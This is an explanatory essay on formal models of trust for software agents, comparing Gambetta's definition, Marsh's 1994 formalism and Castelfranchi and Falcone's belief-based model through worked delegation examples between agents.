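# Formal models of trust for artificial agents: how their assumptions differ

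## What a formal model of trust has to specify

A formal model of trust is a set of rules by which a computer program works out how far to rely on another party, and when. These programs are usually agents, meaning software that pursues a task with some independence and deals with other software. Research on such models dates from the 1990s, when Stephen Marsh's doctoral thesis turned what sociologists and psychologists had written about trust into formulas that an agent could calculate. Many models followed, and they differ in what they model. Viljanen, in *Towards an Ontology of Trust*, compared thirteen of them and found similar concepts under different names and, more troublingly, different concepts under the same name. Viljanen defines a trust model as the formal or computational realisation of a definition of trust, whether stated or implicit, so a formula for trust always assumes some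 view of what trust is.

A separate line of work from the same decade uses the word "trust" for access control. These programs check signed credentials against a policy and grant or refuse a request. Moyano, Fernandez-Gago and Lopez (2012), in *A Conceptual Framework for Trust Models*, distinguish these systems from models based on Marsh's work, which are meant to measure how reliable another party is.

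### Why an agent needs a rule for relying on others

A program does not need to trust its own subroutine, because its designer can read the subroutine's code and the subroutine cannot refuse to run. Trust becomes necessary when the other party belongs to someone else. *Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004) describes networks whose agents have different owners with different aims, and where any agent can leave and return. An agent could sell poor goods, leave as soon as the buyer pays, and rejoin under a new identity. A buyer that knew everything about its possible partners could assign a probability to each outcome and choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the outcomes' values weighted by their probabilities. Real agents have to choose whom to deal with even though they have limited computing power and bandwidth and know little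 about their partners' strategies and interests.

Good rules of encounter reduce an agent's need to judge its partners. For example, the designer of an auction can try to arrange it so that no bidder gains by lying. Ramchurn and colleagues call the result system-level trust. But such rules can reduce efficiency and do not cover everything, so the agent also needs its own beliefs about particular partners.

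Today's agents, which run on large language models, are in much the same position. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, is a standard that lets agents find each other and exchange tasks. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an agent using A2A cannot see the other agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan. It gets a card describing the other agent, an identifier for the task and a report of the states the task passes through. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that agents write these descriptions of themselves and nobody is obliged to vouch for them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes three cases by who governs the agents. An organisation knows the agents it deploys, a group of organisations can bind one another by agreement, and an agent in an open environment can only judge others by their behaviour, which is easy to manipulate.

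The vocabulary is fairly settled. The *trustor* is the agent that relies, or considers relying, on another party, and the *trustee* is the party that is, or might be, relied on. Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, requires the trustor to be a "thinking entity" only in the sense that it can assess and decide on the basis of information and past experience. The trustee need not be an agent, since people also trust cryptographic keys. Trust runs in one direction, from trustor to trustee, and it has a scope. One may trust a party to relay messages, to use Viljanen's example, but not to transfer money.

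*Trustworthiness* is how far the trustee would actually do what is needed, whatever the trustor believes, so a trustor can trust a trustee too much or too little. *Reputation* is what a group of agents holds or reports about a trustee. Jøsang distinguishes it from trust by noting that someone can trust a person because of a good reputation, or despite a bad one if private knowledge outweighs it. *Delegation* is handing a task to another agent as part of one's own plan. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*, stress that the delegating agent also passes on authority and responsibility, so delegation involves more than dividing up a task.

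### The estimate, the decision and the act

"I trust her with the keys" can report an opinion, announce a choice, or describe a situation in which she already has the keys. This ambiguity rarely causes problems in conversation, but it does in a program, where each meaning corresponds to a different step. The first step is to estimate how likely the trustee is to perform. The second is to decide whether to rely on the trustee, based on that estimate and any other relevant factors. The third is the act of relying, which in this example is handing over the keys.

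Jøsang uses the example of an old rope to separate the first two. In a fire drill, participants must climb down from a third-floor window on a rope that looks worn, and someone who thinks it might snap will refuse. In a real fire, with the rope as the only way out, the same person will probably use it. The rope and the person's opinion of it are the same, but staying in the building is now more dangerous. Jøsang calls the estimate "reliability trust" and the willingness to depend "decision trust", and observes that most models represent reliability trust.

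*Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000) treats the degree of trust as continuous but the decision to trust as all or nothing, since an agent either delegates the task or keeps it. Only delegation makes the trustor vulnerable to the trustee. An agent can be badly mistaken about another without being harmed, provided it never delegates anything to it.

To turn a continuous estimate of trust into a yes-or-no decision, a model needs a *threshold*, the value that trust must exceed before the agent delegates. eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *And so, to Calculations* distinguishes how much trust you have in a situation from how much you need. Tomašev and colleagues use the word "trust" for both. They first define it as the delegator's degree of belief that the delegatee can carry out a task in line with its constraints and intent. In the next paragraph,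 where they contrast trust with reputation, they describe it as a private threshold that the delegator sets. The degree of belief is the trust an agent has, the threshold is the trust it needs, and an agent could raise either without changing the other.

### Gambetta's definition

Later models commonly start from a definition by the sociologist Diego Gambetta. In *Trust*, a collection of essays he edited, Gambetta (1988) defines trust as "a particular level of the subjective probability" that one agent assigns to another agent or a group carrying out some action. The full definition, which Viljanen reproduces, also requires that the trustor make this assessment before it can monitor the action, or regardless of whether it ever could, and that the action affect what the trustor itself does.

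A subjective probability is an agent's degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two trustors may give the same trustee different values without either having miscalculated, since they may have seen different things. The condition about monitoring picks out the cases where trust matters, because an agent that can watch every step and intervene depends much less on its opinion of the other party. Under the last condition, a forecaster who gives a stranger a 90% chance of repaying a loan is not trusting the stranger if nothing the forecaster does depends on it.

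On this definition, trust is an estimate. Gambetta addresses the decision to cooperate elsewhere, in a sentence that Castelfranchi and Falcone quote. He writes that calling someone trustworthy implies that the probability of helpful, or at least harmless, action is "high enough" for us to consider cooperating. "High enough" implies a threshold, which a programmer has to set as a number.

The definition suits programmers in other respects, because an agent can estimate a probability from records and update it as new results come in. Some economists concluded that, under this definition, the word "trust" adds nothing to "probability". A single number leaves out a good deal, however. For example, an agent that is able but often unwilling can have the same probability of success as one that is willing but often clumsy.

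### Two readings of the word

Formal models of trust draw on two views of what "trust" refers to. Some researchers treat it as an attitude, a mental state of the trustor made up of beliefs, goals and expectations about the trustee. Baratella, Amaral and colleagues define it as the trustor counting on the trustee to act in a way that benefits the trustor's goals. On this view, a software agent trusts only if something in it functions as beliefs and goals, and a good model describes how those relate to each other.

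The other reading takes trust as a metaphor. The designer wants an agent that delegates cautiously, or a network that performs reliably, and "trust" is a convenient label for the variable that helps to bring this about. The peer-to-peer system Poblano, one of Viljanen's thirteen, lends itself to this reading. Its "risk" is a statistic about how reachable other computers are and how well they perform, and the danger it measures is that of not getting the information. Rename the variable "expected retrieval failure" and the program runs exactly as before. (Some critics go further and hold that a human word misleads when people apply it to machines at all.)

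A model's formula often does not settle which reading of trust applies. Ramchurn and colleagues define trust as an agent's belief that the other party will do what it says, or will reciprocate, when it could gain more by defecting. "Belief" here could mean a mental state or a stored number. The reading affects what counts as a fault in a model. A model without goals is incomplete if trust is an attitude that involves goals, but if trust is a label for useful behaviour, the same model is deficient only when its agents delegate badly.

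### Four questions for any model

Four questions bring out most of what divides the models.

1. What does the model take trust to be?
2. Does trust have parts that the agent assesses separately?
3. Do the trustor's goals enter the calculation?
4. Where do the numbers come from?

A paper's verbal definition of trust can differ from its formula. Viljanen reports that the designers of SULTAN, a trust management system, included competence in their verbal definition but left it out of the computation. An agent running SULTAN calculates with the formula, so the formula is the better guide to what trust means in the model.

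Splitting trust into parts, such as ability and willingness, is called *decomposition*. Few of the models Viljanen surveyed include competence. Viljanen suggests this is because an automated client can be assumed to have at least some technical competence in following its specification. That assumption was sensible for the web services of the time, but it is much less safe for agents built on language models, whose planning Tomašev and colleagues describe as often brittle and prone to subtle failures.

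Models can account for the trustor's goals at different points. Marsh's model calculates the trust value partly from the utility of a situation, which is its measurable benefit, and its importance, which is the trustor's own valuation. SECURE, another system in Viljanen's survey, leaves risk out of the formal trust model and adds an analysis of costs and benefits as a later step. Agents built on the two designs might well make the same choices, but their trust values would mean different things, so it would be a mistake for one agent to use the other's value of 0.6 as its own.

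Finally, a model has to specify its *parameters*, the numbers that it needs but does not derive. If these are guesses, the model can give an arbitrary answer even when every step is exact. One parameter is the starting value that an agent assigns to a trustee it has never met. Moyano and colleagues find that some models include a first phase for setting starting values, while others simply assume that the values exist. They call a model's leaning towards high or low starting values its "trust propensity". Weights are also parameters. Free Haven, another system in Viljanen's survey, has one that governs how quickly outside recommendations shift an agent's opinion. The threshold is a parameter too, and for Castelfranchi and Falcone it depends partly on how much risk the individual agent will accept.

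### The delegation example

A small example lets us compare the answers numerically. Agent A has one job to delegate and two candidates, B and C. A knows each candidate's record on ten past jobs.

| Candidate | Completed | Refused | Botched |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 8 | 0 | 2 |

In the routine version of the job, its utility and its importance to A are both 0.5, on a scale with a maximum of 1. In the urgent version, both are 0.9.

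The candidates have equal records, so a model that counts only completed and failed jobs must give B and C the same value. A model that ranks one above the other must treat their kinds of failure differently.

The failures differ because a refusal points to a lack of willingness and a botched job to a lack of competence. Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that this distinction affects what a trustor will decide and which precautions make sense. Better terms might persuade B but wouldn't improve C's skill. Closer supervision or a simpler task might help C, but B could still refuse. The damage may also come at different times. If B refuses at the start, A can still turn to C, but A may not discover that C has botched the job until after the deadline.

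Comparing the urgent and routine versions of the job shows whether a model takes goals into account. If it doesn't, A gets the same trust values for both. Otherwise, the urgency may change the trust value, the threshold, or both.

A's task is easier in the example than in real systems, for two reasons. First, A knows why each job failed, whereas Tomašev and colleagues warn that the opacity of current delegation between AI agents makes it hard to tell incompetence from malice. Second, every refusal counts against B. The same researchers say that agents should refuse some requests, including malicious ones, so an agent with two refusals on its record may have been right both times.

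## Marsh's formalism of 1994: trust multiplied by what is at stake

In the early 1990s, designers of multi-agent systems mostly assumed that their agents would behave well towards each other. In his doctoral thesis, *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, Marsh (1994) argued that this assumption works in a laboratory but not outside it, where some agents are unreliable and a few may be malicious. As far as he could find, the thesis was the first work to formalise trust for use in a program.

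Marsh collected intuitions and findings about how trust behaves, then looked for simple formulas that would behave the same way. He did not start from a definition of trust, because the literature offered too many. Anyone with their own definition could test the formulas against it. He kept the mathematics elementary because he "would prefer to be obviously wrong rather than imprecise", and he lists many of the formalism's faults.

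### Three kinds of trust

Marsh distinguishes three kinds of trust, each a number from −1 up to but not including +1. *Basic trust*, Tₓ, is agent x's overall disposition to trust, which comes from all its past experience and concerns nobody in particular. *General trust*, Tₓ(y), is how far x trusts y overall. *Situational trust*, Tₓ(y, α), is how far x trusts y in situation α. For instance, Marsh would trust his brother to drive him to the airport but not to fly the plane.

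A value of −1 means complete distrust. Zero can mean that x has never met y or has no view either way, so it differs from mild distrust. The scale excludes +1 because that would be blind trust, which Marsh does not count as trust. He thinks an agent must have considered someone in order to trust them, and an agent that trusts blindly has not.

### The two formulas

An agent deciding whether to cooperate compares two numbers. The first is situational trust:

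Tₓ(y, α) = Uₓ(α) × Iₓ(α) × T̂ₓ(y)

U is the utility of the situation to x, from −1 to +1, and I is its importance to x, from 0 to +1. The hat on the last term means that x estimates general trust from memory. Marsh illustrates the difference between utility and importance with a game of dice in Las Vegas. The winnings could be enormous, so the utility is high, but no rational person expects to win, so the importance is negligible. If the dice were loaded in the player's favour, playing would become much more important, but the utility of winning might stay the same.

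The second number is the cooperation threshold:

Cooperation Thresholdₓ(α) = [Perceived Riskₓ(α) / (Perceived Competenceₓ(y, α) + T̂ₓ(y))] × Iₓ(α)

If situational trust is above the threshold, x cooperates. Otherwise it doesn't.

Marsh says little about how to measure risk. An agent with plenty of experience can work from the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and one with none has to fall back on how far it trusts its own judgement in such cases. He is more definite about competence:

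- If x has seen y do similar work, perceived competence is the average of what x experienced.
- If x knows y only from other kinds of work, it takes the average from those and multiplies it by its estimate of general trust.
- If y is a stranger, x multiplies its own basic trust by the importance of the situation.

An earlier version of the threshold divided risk by competence alone. Marsh later found this too shallow and added trust to the divisor, so that low trust would make cooperation less likely. The formula has no separate term for the trustee's willingness, whereas Castelfranchi and Falcone later required separate beliefs about what a trustee can do and what it will do.

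### Optimists, pessimists and realists

Agent x calculates the estimate T̂ₓ(y) from the values of trust in y that it remembers from similar situations. Depending on its disposition, it takes the highest value (an optimist), the lowest (a pessimist) or the mean (a realist). For example, if agent A remembers trusting B at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, its estimate is 0.9 as an optimist, 0.3 as a pessimist and 0.6 as a realist.

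An agent's memory is limited, and it might keep only its last ten dealings with another agent. An optimist bases its estimate of trust on a single peak in that memory, so once it forgets the peak, the estimate can drop sharply even though the other agent has done nothing wrong. Marsh considers this a major problem, though he expects trust to change too gradually for such peaks to be common.

### The routine job and the urgent job

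The delegation example gives utility and importance values, both 0.5 for the routine job and both 0.9 for the urgent one. The other inputs are assumptions.

Marsh has no rule for turning a count of successes and failures into a trust value, which the beta reputation system later took as its starting point. He does explain how to convert a scale from 0 to 1 into his own, with 0.5 becoming 0. A success rate of 0.8 therefore becomes a general trust of 0.6 for both B and C. Suppose A's trust in each has been steady, so all three dispositions give the same estimate. For competence, B gets 1, since it succeeded at every job it attempted, and C gets 0.8. Let the risk be 0.5 throughout.

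For B and the routine job, situational trust is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15. The threshold is 0.5 / (1 + 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.156, which is slightly higher, so A does not delegate.

| Job | Candidate | Situational trust | Threshold | A's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | B | 0.150 | 0.156 | Does not delegate |
| Routine | C | 0.150 | 0.179 | Does not delegate |
| Urgent | B | 0.486 | 0.281 | Would delegate |
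| Urgent | C | 0.486 | 0.321 | Would delegate |

A's trust in B more than triples when the job is urgent, although B's record is the same. A's trust values for B and C are equal, but B's threshold is lower because a refusal leaves B's competence intact, while a botched job lowers C's. One method Marsh suggests is to pick the candidate with the widest gap between trust and threshold, in which case A gives the urgent job to B.

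A's disposition can change the decision. With the remembered values of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, a pessimistic A has a trust in B of 0.243 for the urgent job, below the threshold of 0.346, so it does not delegate. An optimistic A has a trust of 0.729, above its threshold of 0.237, so it delegates.

### Whether trust should rise with the stakes

Marsh defends the effect of importance under the heading "Problems with Importance", arguing that important things have to get done. He also expects the threshold to compensate, since importance multiplies it too.

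In fact the two effects cancel out completely. Writing R for risk and C for competence, A delegates when

U × I × T̂ > R × I / (C + T̂)

As long as I and C + T̂ are both positive, this simplifies to

U × T̂ × (C + T̂) > R

So importance affects the decision only with a stranger, whose perceived competence depends on it. A delegates the urgent job only because its utility is higher. Marsh, however, writes that an agent is less likely to take on a situation of high utility if its importance is low.

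If importance is zero, trust and the threshold are both zero. Marsh concludes that the agent will then always cooperate. But his rule requires trust to be above the threshold, so the agent would never cooperate. He leaves the problem to future work.

The simplified formula also gives a limit that risk must stay below for A to delegate. For the routine job, the limit is 0.48 with B and 0.42 with C. For the urgent job, it is 0.86 with B and 0.76 with C. An urgent job may well carry more risk than a routine one. If A put the risk of the urgent job at 0.8, it would still delegate to B but not to C. Any extra caution about high stakes therefore has to come from the risk value, the input Marsh gives the least guidance on.

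Marsh offers a second threshold formula for an agent that mainly needs the job done, perhaps by a deadline. It moves importance into the divisor:

Cooperation Thresholdₓ(α) = Perceived Riskₓ(α) / [(Perceived Competenceₓ(y, α) + T̂ₓ(y)) × Iₓ(α)]

B's threshold is then 0.625 for the routine job and 0.347 for the urgent one. A makes the same decisions as before, but importance now both raises trust and lowers the threshold.

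Whether trust should rise with the stakes depends on what the trust value measures. In his survey of the literature, Marsh says that trust values represent subjective probabilities of trustworthy behaviour by the trustee. By that definition the formula is wrong, because A's deadline doesn't make B more likely to be trustworthy, just as the worn rope in Jøsang's example is no stronger in a real fire. When he introduces the formula, though, Marsh describes situational trust as a weighted probability that x will act as if it trusts y. That measures A's willingness to rely on B, which can reasonably increase when A has more to gain. But a reported value of 0.486 then reflects both A's deadline and B's record, and another agent cannot separate the two.

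### Negative values, linearity and subjectivity

The formulas give strange results when values are negative. Suppose a situation would harm A (utility −0.5) and A distrusts B (general trust −0.5). At full importance, situational trust is +0.25, the same as for a useful job (+0.5) and an agent that A trusts (+0.5). Marsh calls this behaviour Machiavellian. In one chapter he describes it as an "unexpected bonus", because A in effect trusts B not to carry out the harmful task, but in his conclusions he lists the multiplication of negative values among the formalism's limitations.

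The threshold formula gives worse results when A distrusts B. Suppose that B's competence is 0.2, A's general trust in B is −0.7, and the urgent job carries the maximum risk of 1. Competence and trust add up to −0.5, so the threshold is −1.8. A's situational trust is −0.567, which is above the threshold, so A hands a very risky job to an incompetent agent that it distrusts. If competence and distrust cancel out, the threshold becomes infinite. Marsh recognises that negative thresholds are nonsensical and considers going back to the older formula, which leaves trust out of the divisor. In this example, the older formula would give a threshold of 4.5, and A would not hand over the job.

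Multiplying fractions also makes them smaller, which Marsh calls an oddity. On his suggested scale of verbal labels, A's general trust of 0.6 in B counts as "high medium trust", but its situational trust of 0.15 for the routine job counts as "low trust".

Marsh describes his equations as linear, which is only partly accurate. Situational trust is linear in each factor if the other two stay fixed, but the threshold divides by trust and competence, so equal changes in either have unequal effects on it. Marsh defends the equations as easy to implement, understand and correct, but he admits that they lack flexibility and leaves open whether a linear formalism can represent trust adequately.

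Marsh calls subjectivity a major problem. One person may regard 50% trust as average, while another regards it as very high. Verbal labels don't solve this, because agents can also disagree about what "high" means, and labels hide small differences that numbers would show.

### The furniture removers

Marsh's main worked example concerns agents that have to move furniture too heavy for one of them. Agent y considers asking z for help. It estimates its general trust in z at 0.63. With a utility of 0.8 and an importance of 0.5, this gives a situational trust of 0.252. With a risk of 0.4 and a competence of 0.7, the threshold is 0.15. Agent y then halves the threshold, because the two regularly return each other's favours, and is ready to cooperate.

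In a second version, y has strict orders to move the furniture, so the importance rises to 0.85, but its trust estimate is only 0.25. Situational trust is 0.17, below the threshold of 0.243, and there is nobody else to ask. Marsh suggests "safety nets" for such cases. The agents could move each piece a little at a time, carry both pieces together, negotiate, or rely on the threat of social sanctions. The choice can depend on how far trust falls short of the threshold, so the numbers are useful even when trust is too low for cooperation.

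The third version adds a stranger, a professional remover with a perceived competence of 0.99. Agent y has no history with the stranger, so it uses its own basic trust of 0.5. The stranger's threshold is 0.084, just below z's 0.085. But y trusts z more and again halves z's threshold because of their exchange of favours, so it chooses z. Marsh picked all these values to illustrate the formulas, and the example does not test whether they are realistic.

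### Experiments with simulated agents

To try out the formulas, Marsh programmed agents to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In his standard version, both score 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. After each game, an agent's general trust in the other player rose by 10% if both had cooperated and fell by 10% if the other player had defected. If the agent had defected and the other player had cooperated, its trust in that player rose by 1%.

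In the first experiments, Marsh paired an agent with high trust in its partner (0.86) with one whose trust started at only 0.08. He wanted to see whether steady cooperation could raise the second agent's trust.

| Suspicious agent | Games it could remember | When it began to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Realist | No fixed limit | Still defecting after 170 games |
| Realist | 10 | After 127 games |
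| Realist | 1 | After 22 games |
| Optimist | No fixed limit | After 13 games |
| Optimist | 10 | After 13 games |

The realist learned slowly because its early values kept the average down. A shorter memory dropped those values. After 112 games with unlimited memory, the suspicious realist had 555 points and its partner had none, yet the partner was still cooperating. The partner had started with a situational trust of 3.71, far outside the stated range. Marsh acknowledges that the program's simple method of deriving utility from the payoffs sometimes produced values that were too high.

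In later experiments, Marsh placed 21 agents on a 10-by-19 grid, where two agents played whenever one tried to move onto the other's square. In one run, all the agents wandered aimlessly. Six chose their moves in the game at random, and the other fifteen were optimists, pessimists and realists in equal numbers. Random players took four of the top five places, and the winner did well because it happened to defect almost every time. When Marsh let the fifteen trusting agents tend to move towards others they trusted, with the same mix of agents and the same payoffs, the mean score rose from 105 to 187. Random players still took three of the top five places, apparently by drifting into groups of cooperators and exploiting them.

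Without random players, the mean rose to 277. The top scorer never defected and was at the centre of a stable group. After 100 rounds, Marsh scattered the agents by hand, and a group soon formed around the same agent again.

He also ran experiments in which low scorers periodically adopted the strategies of high scorers. One run started with seven agents of each disposition and ended with nine optimists, seven pessimists and five realists. Marsh calls this inconclusive. In another run, the number of random players fell from six to one.

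These results are weak evidence for the formalism. Marsh repeated the experiments but reports only a typical run of each, and an agent's score depended heavily on how many games it happened to play. He noticed only when he ran the program that percentage adjustments could never raise trust from below zero to above it, however well the other agent behaved. He switched to fixed steps for the final experiment. A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma can cooperate or defect but cannot try and fail, so the experiments do not test how well the model handles competence, which matters for delegation. Marsh concludes that it is too early to say whether trust benefits the agents that use it.

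### Human trust and "as if" trust

Marsh wanted to understand people as well as build better agents. He presents the formalism as a step towards properly understanding human trust and hopes that social scientists will use it to discuss the subject precisely. He also finds that his agents behave remarkably like people, for instance when an agent keeps trusting a partner that exploits it.

Marsh does not claim that the agents trust the way people do. He makes "no claims about the validity of the workings of the formalism" and says only that the results are "as if" an agent had used real trust. Human trust, he writes, is largely unconscious and clouded by emotions, and an artificial agent might need emotions to reproduce it. He expects "emotionless trust" to offer at most a rational approach to the same decisions. His formulas therefore fit the reading of trust as a metaphor more easily than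 as an attitude. The experiments show that programs can use the formulas and that cooperative groups can form, but they include no human players or data on human decisions.

Marsh (2021), in *Trust Systems*, a textbook for students and general readers, still favours simple calculations. He recalls telling a questioner at a talk that he called his formalisation "pseudo-maths" because he didn't really like maths. He now says that he doesn't hate maths but thinks "it doesn't have to be hard". In his view, researchers trying to handle attacks and special cases have made models of trust and reputation so complex that only someone with a PhD in maths can decipher them, though he admits that this may sound like an exaggeration. His own formulas of 1994 are simple enough that a reader can show with school algebra that importance cancels out.

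## Castelfranchi and Falcone: trust as a structure of beliefs and goals

Marsh left open whether his agents really trusted anyone. By contrast, Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, of the Italian National Research Council in Rome, define trust in their 2000 paper as a mental state made up of beliefs and goals, and only then derive a number from the beliefs. They regard most other attempts to quantify trust as "ad hoc and arbitrary", because nobody had first defined what the numbers measured.

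### Why a trustor needs goals and beliefs

Castelfranchi and Falcone hold that only a "cognitive agent", one with its own goals and beliefs, can trust. Trust always serves something the agent wants. If agent A does not care whether a job gets done, A can predict that B will do it but cannot trust B to do it. Trust also consists of beliefs about the trustee, so an agent without beliefs cannot trust. The trustee needs neither goals nor beliefs. In a 2020 handbook chapter, Castelfranchi and Falcone apply trust to instruments and technologies as well as people.

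In Castelfranchi and Falcone's account, whether a program can trust depends on what counts as a goal or a belief. They say their analysis suits agents built on the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. A BDI program keeps separate records of what it takes to be true, what it has to achieve and which plans it is carrying out. Someone who denies that artificial agents have mental states, as the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo does, would say that these records are only data structures with psychological names.

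Castelfranchi and Falcone also argue that partners who share a goal have to trust each other, even if neither could profit by letting the other down, because the success of each depends on what the other does. They reject the idea that trust belongs mainly to situations like the Prisoner's Dilemma, the game Marsh used in his experiments. In their view, even small risks require some trust, whereas the psychologist Morton Deutsch had limited trust to cases where the trustor stands to lose more than it could gain.

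### The seven beliefs

The paper lists seven beliefs. If A trusts B with a job, A believes the following:

1. *Competence*: B can do the job and produce the result A needs.
2. *Disposition*: B will actually do it.
3. *Dependence*: A needs B for the job, or is at least better off relying on B than not.
4. *Fulfilment*: A will reach its goal, thanks to B.
5. *Willingness*: B has decided to do the job and intends to do it.
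6. *Persistence*: B's intention is stable, and no serious conflict will change B's mind.
7. *Self-confidence*: B knows that it can do the job.

The core beliefs on the list are competence and disposition, and A can hold both about a tool. When the trustee has a mind, its disposition depends on what it intends, so A has to have beliefs about its willingness, persistence and self-confidence. This is why Castelfranchi and Falcone say that a trustor needs a "theory of the mind" of the trustee. The dependence belief is about A's own position, and the fulfilment belief is about the outcome. A can hold the fulfilment belief without the others, since A can trust that something will happen without knowing what will cause it.

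Later work in modal logic reduced the list to a goal and a few beliefs, and researchers have since prompted language models with versions of this definition.

### Williamson's objection

The economist Oliver Williamson argued that calling a decision to accept a risk "trust" has "no obvious value added". In business, he wrote, people weigh hazards, safeguards and net benefits, and an economist can describe this without mentioning trust. He considered "calculative trust" a contradiction in terms and reserved the word "trust" for special relations between family, friends and lovers. He also thought that talk of trust in commerce was harmful, because only innocent people believe it, which gives cynics an advantage.

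One of Williamson's examples, taken from sociology, is a girl who lets a boy accompany her although he might assault her. He thinks she either misjudged the risk or could not think of a polite refusal in time, and that the concept of trust adds nothing to this explanation.

Castelfranchi and Falcone agree with him that if trust is only a subjective probability, as in Gambetta's definition, researchers should drop the word. But they ask where the probability comes from. Suppose the girl's father is worried and questions his son, who goes to the same school as the boy. The father would ask about the boy's character and upbringing rather than the probability of an assault, and he would not care about the boy's artistic talent or the colour of his car. A theory that starts from the probability cannot explain why some of this information matters and the rest does not.

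Such a theory also doesn't explain how to change the probability. Economists can treat promises, norms and friendship as incentives, since these affect what a person has reason to do. Castelfranchi and Falcone object that this leaves out ability and self-confidence. Training, for example, can make someone more likely to succeed without changing what they want.

Castelfranchi and Falcone's reply shows convincingly that a single number is a poor guide to action, but it is less convincing as a defence of the word "trust". An engineer can divide a pump's risk of failure into worn parts and power cuts, and choose a different remedy for each, without any theory of trust. Economists can also estimate skill and incentives separately. Their model's distinctive claim is that a trustor has to represent what the trustee intends and how firmly. If the trustee has no intentions, Williamson's vocabulary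 of risk describes the situation equally well.

### Internal and external trust

Castelfranchi and Falcone divide trust by where success or failure would come from. *Internal trust* concerns the trustee's competence and disposition. *External trust* concerns circumstances such as opportunities, resources and possible interference. Someone who says "I completely trust him but he cannot succeed" has high internal trust and low external trust.

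They give two reasons for keeping these apart even when the overall probability of success is the same. First, trustors may decide differently. Some might accept a hard task with a partner they believe in but refuse an easy one with a partner they doubt. Second, the remedies differ, as they do for B's refusals and C's botched jobs. If A doubts the circumstances rather than its partner, it can remove obstacles, arrange guarantees or improve the infrastructure.

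The two kinds of trust can also compensate for each other. A can rely on a partner it trusts less if the environment is safe, and it can accept less monitoring if it trusts its partner strongly. Castelfranchi and Falcone regard contracts and surveillance as grounds for a different kind of trust, whereas some researchers describe them as substitutes for trust.

The division also affects how an agent should learn. In *Trusting Agents for Trusting Electronic Societies* (Falcone, Barber and colleagues, 2005), a collection of workshop papers, Boella and van der Torre quote Falcone and Castelfranchi's criticism of models that, like Marsh's, simply raise trust after a success and lower it after a failure. An agent should first determine whether the trustee or the environment caused the result, and whether the cause is lasting or occasional. Boella and van der Torre add that a good experience need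 not raise trust, since the partner may have kept its promise only because doing so suited it at the time.

### The degree of trust

The formula for the degree of trust multiplies three values:

Degree of trust = opportunity × ability × willingness

Willingness is itself a product:

Willingness = intention × persistence

Each value is the "credibility" of a belief, meaning how certain the trustor is of it. The degree of trust lies between 0 and 1.

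In the delegation example, ability has the same values as competence in Marsh's model, 1.0 for B and 0.8 for C. B's intention is 0.8 because it refused twice, and C's is 1.0 because it accepted every job. We assume that opportunity is 1.0 for both and that neither abandons a job after accepting it.

| Candidate | Opportunity | Ability | Intention | Persistence | Degree of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
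| B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The degrees of trust are equal, so an agent that stored only those could not choose between B and C, but A can if it also stores the components of each degree. Suppose refusals come immediately and botched jobs come to light only after the deadline. A should then ask B first, because B does the job with a probability of 0.8, and if B refuses, A can still turn to C, which succeeds with a probability of 0.8. The chance of success is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. If A asks C first, the chance is only 0.8, because C always accepts and A would learn of a failure too late to ask B.

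The values of the parts also depend on how A explains the failures. If C failed at its two jobs because the network was down, its ability is 1.0 and the opportunity is 0.8. The product is still 0.8, but training C would not help, and A should repair the network or wait until it works.

Three of the seven beliefs do not appear in the formula: dependence, fulfilment and self-confidence. Because dependence is left out, A's trust in B is 0.8 whether A has no alternative or could easily do the job itself. Fulfilment is better understood as the result of the calculation than as an input. The paper does not explain why self-confidence is absent. Self-doubt might make a trustee less likely to commit itself, in which case its effect is already part of intention. The formula also includes opportunity, which is not one of the seven beliefs.

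A's trust in B also doesn't depend on the value of the goal, so it is 0.8 for both the routine job and the urgent one. Marsh's situational trust, by contrast, combines A's deadline and B's record in one number.

### Whether the parts are independent

Castelfranchi and Falcone assume that the credibilities are independent, but their own analysis gives reasons to doubt this. They write that a competent trustee can create opportunities and deal with obstacles, so high ability should raise the estimate of opportunity. An agent that doubts its ability may also be less inclined to commit itself.

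Suppose another candidate, D, would accept eight jobs out of ten and has the skill for eight out of ten. The formula gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. But D completes eight jobs if it refuses exactly the two it lacks the skill for, and only six if it accepts those two and refuses two it could have done. The true success rate can therefore be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8, depending on how well D knows its own limits, which is a good reason to take justified self-confidence seriously.

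The assumption makes no difference to the product for B and C, because each has only one value below 1. It does matter for the remedy, because A knows B's ability only from the jobs that B accepted. If B refused the other two because it couldn't do them, its ability over all ten jobs is 0.8. Paying B more might then persuade it to accept everything, but A would get two failed jobs instead of two refusals.

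Multiplication also makes the result depend on how many components the model divides trust into. Four values of 0.9 give a product of 0.66, which is too low if the same underlying quality, such as experience, raises all four. An agent with a more detailed model could therefore end up with lower trust only because it multiplies more numbers.

### From a degree of trust to a decision

A considers the value of the goal when deciding whether to delegate. Broadly, Castelfranchi and Falcone hold that A should delegate when the expected benefit of success exceeds the risk of failure. They note that a full calculation would also compare other partners and courses of action.

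The delegation example gives no figure for the damage, so this simplified version assumes that failure would harm A as much as success would benefit it. For the routine job, the expected benefit is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. For the urgent job, the figures are 0.72 and 0.18. Delegation is worthwhile in both cases, and more so for the urgent job.

The model then adds a limit on acceptable damage, which Marsh's formula lacked. Some losses may be so bad that an agent should not risk them, however unlikely they are and however much it could gain. If A's limit is 0.8, it can delegate the routine job but not the urgent one, where failure would cause damage of 0.9.

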